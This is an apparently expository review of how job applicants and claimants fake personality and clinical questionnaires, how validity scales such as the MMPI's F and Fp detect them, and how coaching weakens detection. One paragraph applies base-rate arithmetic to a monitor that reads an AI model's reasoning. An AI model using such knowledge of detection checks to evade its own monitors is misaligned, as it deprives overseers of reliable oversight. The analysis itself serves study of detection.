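Questionnaire scales have a highest answer, so even if every applicant faked equally, many would end up choosing it and their scores would no longer distinguish them, as Seitz, Wetzel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using the multidimensional nominal response model to model faking in questionnaire data*. Applicants also differ in how much they fake. In *Do applicants fake?*, Griffith, Chmielowski and Yoshita (2007) asked people who had applied for a job to take the same test again honestly. Between 30% and 50% had raised their scores when applying, depending on how large a difference the researchers required before counting it. The ranking changed enough to affect who would have been hired. These figures may be somewhat high because everyone took the test as an applicant first, and Hu and Connelly's meta-analysis found larger effects with that order.

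Rosse and colleagues' questionnaire included Paulhus's Impression Management scale, which is meant to detect deliberate faking. They called an applicant's score on this scale extreme if it was at least three standard deviations above the workers' average. Of the 162 applicants with complete data, 21 had extreme scores. When the researchers ranked the 162 by conscientiousness, these extreme scorers made up seven of the top eight, nine of the top 16 and 19 of the top 81. Subtracting the Impression Management score from the conscientiousness score reduced the number of extreme scorers in the top eight from seven to four and moved one applicant from 14th place to first.

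Seven out of eight probably overstates the share who had faked. Conscientious people can honestly give many of the answers that such scales count as suspicious, so some of the seven may have been telling the truth. Griffith and colleagues' design is stronger on this point because it compares each applicant's answers with their own later answers.

Hu and Connelly also found that scores varied slightly less when people were applying. If faking were independent of honest scores, it would add variance, so people with low honest scores probably raise them more, partly because they have more room to do so. Suppose honest scores have variance 1 and faking has variance 0.64. If the two were independent, the total variance would be 1.64, and the earlier formula gives a correlation of 0.78 with the honest score. If the total variance instead stays at 1, the covariance between faking and honest scores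 must be −0.32, and the correlation falls to 0.68. Faking can therefore change people's rank order more when the spread of scores stays the same than when it grows.

### Whether faking harms prediction

Employers care about rankings mainly because they use them to predict job performance. The usual measure of success is the correlation between test scores and performance. In 1996 Ones, Viswesvaran and Reiss called social desirability a red herring in personnel selection. In their meta-analysis, scores on social desirability scales correlated at only 0.01 with job performance, and statistically correcting personality scores for social desirability did not improve prediction. Ones and Viswesvaran (1998), in *The Effects of Social Desirability and Faking on Personality and Integrity Assessment*, reached a similar conclusion about integrity tests, which employers use to screen for dishonesty.

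This argument works only if social desirability scales measure faking well. Rosse and colleagues object that most of these scales mix deliberate faking with sincere self-flattery, which is partly a real feature of personality. If a scale captures little of the faking, correcting for its scores leaves most of the faking in place, and prediction would not improve even if faking were seriously harming it.

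Hogan, Barrett and Hogan (2007), in *Personality measurement, faking, and employment selection*, studied 5,266 applicants who were rejected, applied again for the same job six months later and retook the same test. On each scale, no more than 5.2% improved, and scores were as likely to fall as to rise. This is good evidence that rejection doesn't make people fake more, but weak evidence that they were honest to begin with. They were applying for a job both times, and someone who had already given the most attractive answers would have had no reason to change them.

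Correlations can also stay high when faking greatly changes who gets hired. Suppose an employer hires the 50 highest scorers from 1,000 applicants, and 50 of the applicants fake, each raising their score by two standard deviations. If faking is unrelated to honest scores, reported and honest scores still correlate at 0.92. If honest scores correlated at 0.25 with job performance, reported scores would correlate at 0.23, a drop that a study of a few hundred people could easily miss. Yet about 26 of the 50 people hired would be fakers, and the average honest score of those hired would fall from 2.1 standard deviations above the mean to 1.5.

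In a 2003 experiment, Mueller-Hanson and colleagues gave some participants an incentive to score well on a test of achievement motivation and then measured everyone's performance on a task. The test predicted performance less accurately in the group with the incentive, especially among high scorers. The experiment tested the harm from faking more directly than the red-herring analysis did, because it varied the motive to fake instead of relying on a scale to detect faking. However, performance on an experimental task may not resemble performance in a job.

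More recent meta-analyses compare how well tests predict performance when people have a motive to fake and when they don't. In *Evaluating the Impact of Faking on the Criterion‐Related Validity of Personality Assessments*, Speer, Delacruz and colleagues matched 80 pairs of honest and motivated samples. Correlations between test scores and performance were 64% to 72% as large in the motivated samples as in the honest ones. In 55 pairs the motivated group was told to fake, but the correlations were also smaller in the 25 pairs with real applicants. In the earlier example, reported scores correlated 0.68 with honest scores, which would produce a loss of this size if faking were otherwise unrelated to performance.

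Loy, Christiansen and colleagues, in *Personality Test Validity Differs Between Low‐Stakes and High‐Stakes Employment Settings*, found a larger loss in matched studies, where the correlation fell from 0.27 in low-stakes settings to 0.12 in high-stakes ones. In unmatched studies, the correlations were 0.17 and 0.13. The two high-stakes figures are almost the same, so the disagreement is mainly about how well the tests work when people have little reason to fake. Faking may not explain all of the loss. Researchers can measure current workers' personality and performance at about the same time, but applicants have to be hired before anyone can rate their work, and a longer gap between measurements usually weakens a correlation.

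Together, these results make the strong form of the red-herring view hard to defend. Tests of motivated people still predict performance to some extent, though, and Speer and colleagues conclude that the remaining validity is generally useful.

Some psychologists argue that faking can help, because it takes social skill to recognise and give the expected answer. In a 2007 discussion that Tett and Simonet quote, Kevin Murphy was "more concerned about the failure to fake". A hotel might well want a receptionist who can appear cheerful on a bad day. Tett and Simonet reply that a test of conscientiousness is valid only if it measures conscientiousness. If its scores predict performance because they reflect social skill, the employer has learned something useful but mistaken it for conscientiousness.

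### Models that separate the trait from the faking

Instead of using a separate scale to detect faking, Seitz, Spengler and Meiser (2025), in *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, estimate each person's traits and tendency to fake from the same answers. They use an item-response model, which calculates the probability of every possible answer from characteristics of the person and the item. In simplified form, the probability of answer k, numbered from 0 to 6, is proportional to

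exp(a·k·θ + b·s_k·φ + g_k),

where θ is the person's level of the trait and φ is their tendency to fake. The number s_k, between 0 and 1, is how desirable answer k looks in the situation. The slopes a and b set how strongly the trait and faking affect the item, and g_k allows for some answers being more common than others. The full model also allows for habits such as preferring the ends or the middle of the scale.

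The researchers fixed the values of s_k in advance by asking 63 people to imagine a school leaver applying to a bank and rate the desirability of every answer to all 48 items. They then fitted the model to the answers of 3,046 real applicants for apprenticeships in the German financial industry to estimate the slopes and the correlations between traits, and used the results to estimate each person's traits and faking.

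The method relies on items where the most desirable answer is not the most extreme one. Suppose that for "I am talkative", answer 4 has a desirability of 1 and answer 6 has 0.6. With b = 1.69, the average Seitz and colleagues found, an extra standard deviation of faking multiplies the odds of choosing 4 over 6 by e^(1.69 × 0.4), or about 2. If a = 0.5, an extra standard deviation of extraversion multiplies the odds of choosing 6 over 4 by e^(0.5 × 2), or about 2.7. Faking and extraversion therefore produce different patterns of answers. For "I am well-organized", both faking and conscientiousness make the highest answers more likely, so this item alone can't distinguish them.

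Adding faking to the model made it fit the applicants' answers significantly better. It also reduced the correlations between the five personality traits, which averaged 0.65 when the model included only the traits, 0.46 when it also allowed for habits in using the scale, and 0.19 when it allowed for faking as well. This is what one would expect if faking had inflated the correlations, because someone who wants to look good will raise their scores on several desirable traits at once.

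Seitz and colleagues then applied the model to 365 apprentices who took the test with little at stake. The 546 applicants who were eventually hired had higher faking scores than these apprentices (d = 1.00). Adjusting for faking narrowed the differences between the groups on all five traits, but only the difference in openness was no longer significant. Among all the applicants, faking scores correlated at 0.21 with intelligence, which is consistent with the idea that faking takes some ability.

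The model assumes that everyone agrees about which answers are desirable. It would be wrong about an applicant who thought the bank wanted very talkative people, or one who chose 7 for every trait that sounded good. It also needs enough variety among the items. If there were only one trait and desirability rose steadily along the scale for every item, the model could not separate the trait from faking. A faking score of 0 means an average amount of faking for the sample, not an absence of faking, so the model can't show what share of applicants were honest.

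Seitz and colleagues also tested the method on simulated data, where they knew the true values. When the data contained faking, standard statistical criteria always selected the model that included it. When the data contained none, the criteria correctly rejected that model about 95% to 100% of the time. But the researchers had simulated the answers using the same kind of model and the correct desirability values, so the test only shows how well the method works when its assumptions hold. They had no independent measure of the real applicants' personalities. The lower correlations between traits could mean that the model removed faking, but it might also have removed some genuine overlap. Seitz and colleagues suggest checking the adjusted scores against ratings by other people.

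## How validity scales detect faking and what they measure

Questionnaire designers usually look for faking by including items chosen to expose fakers, counting the suspicious answers, and distrusting the whole questionnaire if there are too many. These items form a validity scale. Some validity scales are meant to detect faking good, as when a job applicant hides their faults. Others are meant to detect faking bad, as when a defendant invents symptoms of mental illness. The evidence for the two kinds of scale differs so much that we can't use findings about one to settle arguments about the other.

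### Items that give fakers away

Test designers try to detect people who fake good by asking about unlikely virtues, as in the invented item "I have never been irritated by a slow queue". Few people can truthfully say this, so an applicant who marks it "true" is either unusually patient or trying to look good. Designers can also describe a common fault, such as "I sometimes put off boring jobs", and count a "false" answer as a sign of faking. One such answer proves nothing, but many of them make faking more likely.

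Validity scales can detect faked illness by asking about rare symptoms. An invented example is the item "I lose my sense of smell when someone says my name". Psychiatric patients almost never report such a symptom, but someone feigning psychosis may agree because it sounds disturbed. *Detection of Feigned Mental Disorders* (Rogers, Sewell and colleagues, 2003) explains that people who feign illness are unlikely to know which symptoms are rare. A related method uses popular mistakes about mental illness. If many people wrongly believe that patients get worse at the full moon, fakers will agree with an item about the full moon more often than patients will.

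Some validity scales measure inconsistency. A questionnaire might include "I fall asleep easily" near the beginning and "It takes me hours to get to sleep" near the end. Someone who marks both "true" has probably misread an item or stopped paying attention. These pairs detect carelessness better than faking, because a competent faker can describe the same imaginary person throughout. Gonzalez, Novo and Farrajota (2022), in *Detecting underreport in real-world assessment contexts*, used inconsistency scales to remove people who had answered at random, or "true" or "false" regardless of content, before looking for faking. Interviewers can also catch fakers by repeating detailed questions, since an invented story is hard to remember. Walczyk, Sewell and DiBenedetto (2018), in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, describe a 172-item interview that does this.

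The overclaiming technique, which Paulhus helped develop, asks people how familiar they are with a list of things, some of which don't exist. Suppose an office job application lists 20 real filing systems and five invented ones. One applicant claims to know 16 of the real systems (80%) and one of the invented ones (20%). Another claims to know 18 (90%) and four (80%). The gap between the two percentages, 60 points for the first applicant and 10 for the second, indicates how much each applicant knows. The average, 50% for the first and 85% for the second, indicates how readily they claim to know things. A false claim can be sincere, though, because an invented name may resemble a real one. Bensch, Paulhus and colleagues note in *Teasing Apart Overclaiming, Overconfidence, and Socially Desirable Responding* that psychologists knew little about how far this technique measures the same thing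 as other tests for self-flattery.

### The main scales

The Minnesota Multiphasic Personality Inventory (MMPI) is a 1940s questionnaire about personality and mental illness. Its second edition, the MMPI-2, has 567 true-or-false items and several validity scales. The table compares some of these scales with two widely used social desirability scales.

| Scale | Items | What raises the score |
|---|---|---|
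| L (Lie) | 15 | Denying common faults |
| K (Correction) | 30 | Denying emotional difficulties |
| S (Superlative Self-Presentation) | 50 | Claiming to be extremely virtuous and well adjusted |
| F (Infrequency) | 60 | Giving answers that are rare in the general population |
| Fp (Infrequency-Psychopathology) | 27 | Giving answers that are rare even among psychiatric patients |
| Marlowe-Crowne | 33 | Claiming uncommon virtues and denying common faults |
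| Paulhus's Impression Management | 20 | Making extreme claims to good behaviour |

L is a list of unlikely virtues, so an alert applicant can often see its purpose. K's purpose is less obvious. *Use of mouse-tracking software to detect faking-good behavior on personality questionnaires* gives the example of an item about being badly hurt by criticism. The MMPI's designers chose items for K whose answers distinguished psychiatric patients with normal-looking results from people who had no disorder.

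The F scale's designers picked answers that were rare among ordinary people, but some of these are common among people who are ill, which shows why the choice of comparison group matters. Rogers and colleagues cite data in which a quarter of clinical patients gave at least 15 of the 60 answers. The designers of Fp corrected this in 1995 by also checking how patients answered. According to *Detecting malingering mental illness in forensics* (De Marchi and Balboni, 2018), Fp counts only answers that fewer than 20% of hospitalised psychiatric patients and fewer than 20% of the general sample gave. Later researchers built a similar scale for prisoners, because honest prisoners often scored high on both F and Fp.

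Douglas Crowne and David Marlowe published their social desirability scale in 1960. An earlier desirability scale had borrowed items from the MMPI, so healthy people could score high by truthfully saying they had no symptoms. Crowne and Marlowe instead wrote items about everyday conduct, such as helping others and admitting mistakes.

Paulhus's questionnaire, the Balanced Inventory of Desirable Responding, has one 20-item scale for each of his two kinds of desirable responding. The impression management items cover behavior people can hardly be mistaken about, such as swearing or listening to private conversations. The self-deceptive enhancement items cover confidence, such as never regretting a decision. People answer from 1 to 7, and in the usual scoring only the two most flattering answers earn a point. "Balanced" means half the items are worded in the opposite direction, so agreeing with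 everything doesn't produce a high score.

### Choosing a cut score

The MMPI-2 converts each count into a T score, on which the general population averages 50 with a standard deviation of 10. Gonzalez and colleagues treat a T score of 65 on L, K or S as critically high. This is 1.5 standard deviations above average, so about 7% of honest people would reach it if their scores followed a bell curve.

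A higher cutoff wrongly flags fewer honest people but misses more fakers. The manual for the MMPI-2-RF, a later, shorter version of the test, recommends cutoffs of 80 on its version of L and 70 on its version of K. In an experiment on faking good, these cutoffs marked only 12 of 135 questionnaires as clearly invalid. *Introducing Machine Learning to Detect Personality Faking-Good in a Male Sample* reports that they detected fakers with 8.8% accuracy.

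Rogers and colleagues set cuts by looking for the score that only 2% of genuine patients would exceed. Patients averaged 65.7 on F, with a standard deviation of 19.03, so the cut is

65.7 + 2.06 × 19.03 ≈ 105.

The same calculation for Fp gives 98. But the 2% applies to all patients together. Patients with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) averaged 86.3 on F with a standard deviation of 21.6, so if their scores follow a bell curve, about 19% of them would exceed 105. On Fp, about 8% would exceed 98. People feigning illness averaged 108 on F, so on the same assumption the cut of 105 would miss about 45% of them.

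In individual studies, the best cutoff ranged from 8 to 30 items for the F scale and from 4 to 9 for the Fp scale. A separate dataset of more than 50,000 patients gave a cutoff of 7 for Fp. Rogers and colleagues recommend Fp as the main scale for detecting feigned illness, largely because its cutoffs are so consistent.

Random answering can push scores above any of these cuts. Someone who tosses a coin for each item will give about 30 of the 60 answers that count towards F and 13 or 14 of the 27 that count towards Fp. The F cut of 105 corresponds to only 20 to 22 of those F answers. An examiner who hadn't checked for inconsistent answers would mistake this person for an extreme case of feigning.

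### Faking good and faking bad

In *Underreporting of Psychopathology on the MMPI-2*, Baer and Miller (2002) pooled studies that compared people told to fake good with people given standard instructions. On average, the groups differed by d = 1.25 on the scales for faking good. Rogers and colleagues' meta-analysis of faking bad drew on 73 studies. People told to feign mental illness differed from genuine patients by d = 2.21 on F and 1.90 on Fp.

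Suppose each scale's cutoff wrongly flags 10% of honest people, and the scores of fakers and honest people follow bell curves with the same spread. A scale with d = 1.25 would then catch 49% of fakers, one with d = 1.90 would catch 73%, and one with d = 2.21 would catch 82%.

Faking bad is usually easier to detect than faking good because the faker has to imitate something unfamiliar. Walczyk and colleagues observe that people who feign mental illness often report symptoms that are rarer or more extreme than those of real patients. Someone faking good only has to describe an unusually well-behaved, contented person, which most people know how to do. People who really are like that honestly give many of the same answers.

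The advantage disappears when genuine patients also give many of the suspicious answers. The F scale separated feigned from real schizophrenia by d = 3.00, but feigned from real PTSD by only d = 1.18, slightly less than the average for faking good.

The comparison group can also make a scale look better than it is. When Rogers and colleagues compared people feigning illness with healthy people who answered honestly, the difference on F rose to 4.05. Much of this difference is there only because one group reported symptoms and the other didn't. A clinician already knows that the person is reporting symptoms and wants to know whether the symptoms are real.

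Most of these results come from people whom researchers told to fake. *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory* (Hawes and Boccaccini, 2009), a meta-analysis of another inventory, found larger effects in such experiments than in studies of real suspected cases. De Marchi and Balboni used both designs with male prisoners in northern Italy. Three tests, including the MMPI-2, distinguished prisoners told to feign illness from those told to answer honestly. Only one of the three, a 75-item screening questionnaire called the SIMS, also distinguished 22 suspected fakers from 35 genuine patients.

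This second result is hard to interpret. Prisoners counted as suspected fakers only if they first received a psychiatric diagnosis after imprisonment and reported few symptoms on a checklist, but someone exaggerating an illness would probably report many. Some of the 22 may not have been faking, or may have stopped by the time they took the tests.

*Clinical Consultation in the Workplace* (2025) lists two MMPI-2-RF scales for faking good and, separately, five for faking bad. *The detection of content based invalid responding* (Ingram and Ternes, 2016) pooled 25 studies of the five faking-bad scales and found effect sizes from 1.08 to 1.43, which are smaller than those for F and Fp on the MMPI-2 but still large enough to be useful. According to Palo Alto University's *You Can’t Pull a Fast One on the MMPI-2*, the MMPI-2's scales can detect feigned illness even when the test-taker has been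 coached.

### What a flag is worth

Even a good scale can produce mostly false alarms if faking is rare. Suppose 1,000 people take a test with a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%. If one in ten fakes, the test flags 80 of the 100 fakers and 90 of the 900 honest people, so only 80 of its 170 flags are right, or 47%. If three in ten fake, it flags 240 of the 300 fakers and 70 of the 700 honest people, and 77% of its flags are right. In general, if p is the share of people who fake,

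share of flags that are right = p × TPR ÷ (p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR).

Gonzalez and colleagues cite Baer and Miller's estimate that 30% of people fake good in settings such as personnel selection and child custody evaluations. The 77% figure would still be too optimistic for these settings, because a scale with d = 1.25 catches only 49% of fakers when it wrongly flags 10% of honest people. About 68% of the people it flagged would be faking, or 35% if only one person in ten faked.

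False positive rates can also be much higher than 10%. Walczyk and colleagues cite a report that the MMPI-2 had misclassified 12% to 55% of people with genuine mental disorders as malingerers. If one person in ten were faking and the test detected 80% of them, a false positive rate of 55% would mean that only 14% of the people flagged were faking.

The same calculation applies to a monitor that reads an AI model's reasoning. If misconduct occurs in 1% of runs, and the monitor has a true positive rate of 80% and a false positive rate of 10%, only about 7% of the runs it flags contain misconduct. Its g-mean² would be 0.72 whether misconduct occurred in 1% of runs or 30%, so a developer also needs an estimate of how common misconduct is to know how far to trust a flag.

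Requiring two scales to agree reduces false alarms. If two scales with these rates made independent errors, 64% of fakers and only 1% of honest people would be flagged by both. With one person in ten faking, 88% of the people flagged by both would be fakers. Real scales share many of their errors, so the gain is smaller. For example, among patients, the MMPI-2's F scale correlates at 0.86 with another of the test's scales that uses the same method on later items.

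Gonzalez and colleagues tested a rule of this kind on 1,378 people from community, workplace and clinical settings. It flagged people only if L, K and S all reached 65. The rule separated the three groups better than the alternatives and flagged workplace participants most often, as one would expect if job applicants fake more. The people it flagged also scored lower on the scales for mental illness, which could reflect either faking or being well adjusted. The researchers had no independent way to tell who had faked. Rogers and colleagues excluded such comparisons from their effect sizes for that reason.

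Another approach is to examine the whole pattern of a person's answers. Zickar and Drasgow, in *Detecting Faking on a Personality Instrument Using Appropriateness Measurement*, wrote that desirability and lie scales had limited success. They used an item-response model to find unusual patterns of answers and identified more fakers at low false positive rates.

### What desirability scales measure

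A scale made of unlikely virtues can detect faking only if few honest people can claim many of them. If one person in ten had each of five virtues, and the virtues were unrelated, only one person in 100,000 would have all five. But virtues tend to occur together. Someone with strong self-control may keep their temper, finish dull jobs and avoid gossip, and so get a high score by telling the truth.

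Uziel (2010), in *Rethinking Social Desirability Scales*, judged impression management scales against six criteria and found them unsatisfactory as measures of biased answering. High scorers might instead be defensive people protecting fragile self-esteem, or they might be well adjusted and get on well with others. Evidence on social behaviour, well-being, health and job performance mostly supported the second explanation. Uziel proposed treating the scales as measures of self-control, especially around other people.

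De Vries, Zettler and Hilbig (2014), in *Rethinking Trait Conceptions of Social Desirability Scales*, linked high impression management scores to honesty-humility, a personality trait that includes sincerity, fairness and a lack of greed. If they are right, an employer who rejects high scorers will tend to reject the most honest applicants. Self-reports alone could not establish this link, because someone who exaggerates their virtues on one questionnaire may do so on another. Zettler and colleagues (2015) provided more convincing evidence from behaviour in *Dishonest Responding or True Virtue?*, where people with higher impression management scores cheated less when given the chance.

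Röhner, Thoss and Uziel (2024), in *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring...*, cite several experiments that found no relation between impression management scores and faking. They also trained machine-learning models on the answers of 260 people who had faked an extraversion questionnaire. With one exception, the models could not identify people with high impression management scores from their faked answers. This suggests that high scorers fake in much the same way as other people. But because the researchers had told everyone to fake, the result can't show whether high scorers would choose to fake as often.

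The evidence that high scorers are better people has limits too. Lanz, Thielmann and Gerpott (2022), in *Are Social Desirability Scales Desirable?*, pooled studies that compared desirability scores with how much money people shared in economic games, and found almost no relation. This doesn't refute Uziel, because honest or self-controlled people needn't be generous. But it does count against reading the scores simply as a measure of general virtue, and it doesn't support using them to find people who only pretend to be generous.

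These findings are consistent with Baer and Miller's finding that people told to fake good raise their desirability scores. A desirability score can rise with faking and still identify fakers poorly because, like the scores it is meant to check, it reflects both real virtue and self-presentation. If everyone in one group fakes and nobody in the other does, the difference between their averages mostly reflects faking. But ordinary applicants differ in both virtue and faking, so a high score could come from either.

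### Correcting scores

An examiner can use the validity scale to adjust a person's other scores instead of rejecting anyone who scores high on it. On the MMPI, the examiner adds a fraction of the K score to several of the scales for mental illness, in case a defensive person has hidden symptoms. With a desirability scale, an employer would subtract points from applicants whose answers seem too good.

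In a hypothetical example, three people apply for a job, and their true conscientiousness is known. The employer subtracts a quarter of a point for every point an applicant scores on the desirability scale.

| Applicant | True level | Reported level | Desirability score | Corrected level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest and very careful | 6 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Faking | 4 | 6 | 8 | 4 |
| Honest and fairly careful | 5 | 5 | 2 | 4.5 |

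The correction gives the faker the right score, but it also takes two points from the most conscientious applicant, who now ranks below the fairly careful one. Changing the size of the correction would not separate the first two applicants, because they have the same scores on both scales.

In *Social Desirability Corrections in Personality Measurement*, Ellingson, Sackett and Hough (1999) compared corrected scores with scores from honest answers and found that the correction did not recover people's honest scores. This supports Rosse and colleagues' objection to the red-herring argument. Michels (2004) notes in *Revisiting the Substance Versus Style Debate* that the red-herring argument relies on such corrections failing to improve prediction.

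### The dispute over validity scales

Robert McGrath and colleagues (2010) questioned the use of validity scales more broadly in *Evidence for Response Bias as a Source of Error Variance in Applied Assessment*. They argued that a scale must do more than detect people who fake on instruction. If biased answers are a real problem and the scale detects them, taking its score into account should improve predictions from the rest of the test. For example, a depression questionnaire should predict a later diagnosis less accurately among people with suspicious validity scores than among everyone else.

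McGrath and colleagues found only 41 studies that tested this in practical settings. There were enough studies of personality assessment and the workplace to conclude that support for the scales was weak, but too few studies of emotional disorders, disability claims and forensic cases to draw a conclusion. They found some evidence that random or careless answers reduce accuracy. They concluded that using validity scales was still not sufficiently justified, and that false positives do real harm.

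In *A Misleading Review of Response Bias*, Martin Rohling and colleagues (2011) replied that McGrath and colleagues had excluded relevant research, misread some of the studies they included and overlooked evidence that validity scores matter. They recommended using such measures routinely, and said the evidence was strongest in clinical neuropsychology, where examiners test the effects of brain injury on memory and thinking.

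Neuropsychologists can use tests on which faking leaves clearer evidence. Walczyk and colleagues describe one in which people see 50 drawings and then pick each one out from a pair. Someone who remembered nothing would get about 25 right by guessing and would have about a 0.3% chance of getting 15 or fewer. A score that low suggests the person recognised the drawings and deliberately chose the wrong ones. But examiners usually become suspicious at a much higher score, around 45, because even people with real impairments tend to do well. Like the cutoffs for F and Fp, this one depends on how genuine patients perform.

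The disagreement is partly about what counts as evidence. Rohling and colleagues gave weight to the many studies in which these measures detect feigning, while McGrath and colleagues wanted evidence that using them improves predictions. McGrath and colleagues' test is closer to what an employer or clinician needs, but a useful scale can fail it if few people in a study fake, because even perfect detection will then barely change a correlation. McGrath and colleagues themselves listed the rate of faking and the quality of the outcome measures among the possible reasons for the weak results.

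Some experiments avoid this problem by having many people fake. Palo Alto University's *Psychopathic Personality Inventory*, a summary of one such study, reports that scores on a psychopathy questionnaire agreed much less with related measures when participants had been told to exaggerate or hide problems. The study concluded that the questionnaire's validity scales were necessary and useful. The results are good evidence that faking can make a test less accurate, but they don't show how often the scales would improve a decision about a real patient or defendant.

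In a second reply, McGrath, Kim and Hough (2011) maintained their main conclusion. It is convincing for desirability scales in hiring, where the 41 studies, the failed corrections and the evidence about honest high scorers all support it. It is much less convincing for clinical scales such as Fp, whose designers checked that genuine patients rarely give the suspicious answers. McGrath and colleagues had found too few studies of clinical scales to decide.

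## How coaching defeats validity scales

Unlike most participants in faking experiments, people who fake a test in real life can ask someone how it detects faking. A claimant in a lawsuit has a lawyer, and a job applicant may know somebody who took the same questionnaire. Coaching means telling test-takers what a test measures, how it detects faking, or both. Experiments that separate these kinds of help suggest that knowing how a test detects faking usually helps fakers much more than knowing what it measures.

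### What coaches tell people

In symptom coaching, a person learns the symptoms of the condition they want to imitate, such as the problems that commonly follow a head injury. A job applicant would instead learn what the ideal employee is like. In test coaching, the person learns that the test includes checks for faking, roughly how they work, and how to avoid setting them off.

Symptom coaching often helps little, partly because people already know the main symptoms. *The effect of coaching on the simulated malingering of memory impairment* (Rüsseler, Brett et al., 2008) cites a survey in which 82% of the general public knew that concussion often causes memory problems. A list of common symptoms also doesn't show which symptoms are rare or how mild most cases are, and may even encourage people to overdo their performance. Test coaching can help people avoid the rare symptoms or unlikely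 virtues that validity scales count, while still exaggerating everything else.

### Feigned memory loss

Rüsseler and colleagues randomly assigned 123 healthy people, nearly all of them students, to four groups. One group did their best on a series of memory tests. The other three imagined that they were suing a driver who had hit their car, and tried to convince the examiner that they had brain damage. Of these simulators, 29 received only the story, 30 also received a list of typical symptoms, and 31 received both plus some general advice on taking the tests without being detected. For comparison, 33 patients in rehabilitation after a head injury, most of them severely injured, did their best on the same tests.

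The main test for faking had 100 trials, each a choice between two pictures, and was easier than it looked. Patients averaged 97.8 correct answers, about the same as healthy people doing their best. Simulators who knew only the story averaged 88.1. Those who also knew the symptoms averaged 85.1, so this knowledge did not make them more convincing. Those who received test coaching averaged 93.7, much closer to the patients' average.

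Simulators without test coaching performed similarly on almost every measure whether or not they knew the symptoms, so Rüsseler and colleagues combined the two groups. The table shows how many simulators each measure detected at a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% to 12% of the patients.

| Measure | Caught without test coaching | Caught with test coaching |
|---|---|---|
| Picture test | 63% | 42% |
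| Word-list test (three scores added together) | 37% | 7% |
| Test of memory for 15 simple items | 17% | 6% |
| Average of all three | 49% | 7% |

A stricter cutoff on the picture test caught 88% of simulators who received no test coaching and 68% of those who did. But it wrongly flagged 27% of the patients and 46% of the healthy people who were doing their best.

Combining the tests worked worse than using the picture test alone, partly because the researchers averaged raw scores. Among patients, the word-list score varied more than three times as much as the picture-test score, so the average depended heavily on the word list, which people with real head injuries often find hard. An examiner who looked at each result separately would have kept the information from the best test.

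Response times on the picture test seemed to resist coaching, since a cutoff of 633 milliseconds caught 84% of the test-coached group. This figure is doubtful, however, because the same cutoff supposedly cleared 90% of the patients. Their times averaged 870 milliseconds and varied too little for both that average and the 90% figure to be right.

Even a simple warning can help people evade detection. Suhr and Gunstad (2000), in *The Effects of Coaching on the Sensitivity and Specificity of Malingering Measures*, asked healthy people to perform normally, to simulate a head injury, or to simulate one after being warned that the examiner might try to detect faking. A memory test with two choices per question caught 31.6% of the unwarned simulators but only 6.5% of the warned ones. The warned simulators apparently recognised the test's purpose and avoided answering so badly.

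A combination of scores from a word-list test did much better, identifying 73.6% of the unwarned simulators and 84.8% of the warned ones, with no false positives. Suhr and Gunstad argue that anyone can recall fewer words on purpose, but that it is much harder to keep track of one's answers well enough to fake a realistic pattern of forgetting.

That result looks hard to reconcile with the 7% that Rüsseler and colleagues caught with their word-list score. The two teams combined different scores and gave different coaching, but the comparison groups probably matter too. Suhr and Gunstad had to distinguish simulators from healthy people with normal memories. Rüsseler and colleagues chose cutoffs that most head-injured patients would pass, which made it harder to catch anyone faking a moderate impairment.

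### Feigned mental illness

A 1993 study of feigned schizophrenia on the MMPI-2 by Rogers, Bagby and Chakraborty was one of several experiments suggesting that validity scales work less well on people who know about them. A 2021 meta-analysis by Maria Aparcero and colleagues, which Palo Alto University summarises, pooled 99 studies with 19,536 participants. Symptom coaching did not affect how well the MMPI-2's scales detected feigned illness, but test coaching made detection harder.

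Test coaching weakened some scales much more than others. The difference between fakers and honest people shrank by 40% on F, to 1.19 standard deviations, but by only about 10% on Fp, to 1.29. These figures imply differences of about 1.98 and 1.43 without test coaching. If scores follow bell curves with equal spread and each cutoff wrongly flags 10% of honest people, test coaching would reduce the share of fakers caught from 76% to 46% on F and from 56% to 50% on Fp.

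F is therefore better at detecting naive fakers, and Fp is slightly better at detecting coached ones. A test designer who tried both scales only on naive fakers would choose F, which coaching weakens more. Fp may hold up better because a faker can lower their F score by exaggerating less overall, but avoiding the answers that raise Fp takes some knowledge of how real patients respond.

These averages may overstate how well both scales work, because some of the 99 studies compared fakers with healthy people instead of patients. The finding that symptom coaching doesn't help fakers may not hold for every test. *Development of Cut Scores for Feigning Spectrum Behavior* (McMahon, Craig and Cameron, 2025) cites research on the shorter MMPI-2-RF in which simulators were harder to detect when they had learned about either the disorder or the test.

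In *The Impact of Different Forms of Coaching on the Structured Inventory*, Puente-López, Pina and colleagues (2022) drew finer distinctions between kinds of coaching. They gave 224 simulators a story about someone who had mostly recovered from anxiety and depression after a traffic accident but still wanted compensation. One group received only the story. Three others also received information about symptoms, a warning not to exaggerate, or both, and a fifth learned in detail how tests for feigned symptoms work. All the simulators then took the SIMS screening questionnaire, as did 58 genuine patients who had been in traffic accidents.

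The SIMS distinguished simulators from patients best when the simulators had received only the story or the symptom information, and significantly less well when they had learned how such tests work. But all five simulator groups, including the test-trained ones, averaged above both recommended cutoffs (14 and 16), while the patients averaged 8.7.

On a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 63, the test-trained simulators averaged 6.9, compared with 23.7 for the simulators with only the story and 20.9 for the patients. The test-trained simulators had been so careful not to exaggerate that they seemed much less depressed than the people they were imitating, so their scores would have been weak support for a compensation claim. A validity scale can therefore limit how much people exaggerate even when it fails to catch them.

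Coaching also helps people who want to seem healthier than they are. Berry, Baer and Wetter (1995), in *Effects of Information About Validity Scales on Underreporting of Symptoms*, offered students incentives to hide symptoms on the MMPI-2 and gave them different amounts of information about its validity scales. A later experiment used adults in psychotherapy, who had real problems to hide. The scales meant to detect faking good were reasonably accurate at distinguishing uncoached patients from people who answered under standard instructions. They were somewhat less accurate when patients had been briefly told about the scales, though a few supplementary scales were more resistant to coaching.

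### Coaching to get a job

The benefit of faking good is most obvious in hiring. Coached applicants want a high score on the trait and an ordinary score on the validity scale. Because the two scores come from different questions, applicants don't have to hold back as the test-trained simulators did.

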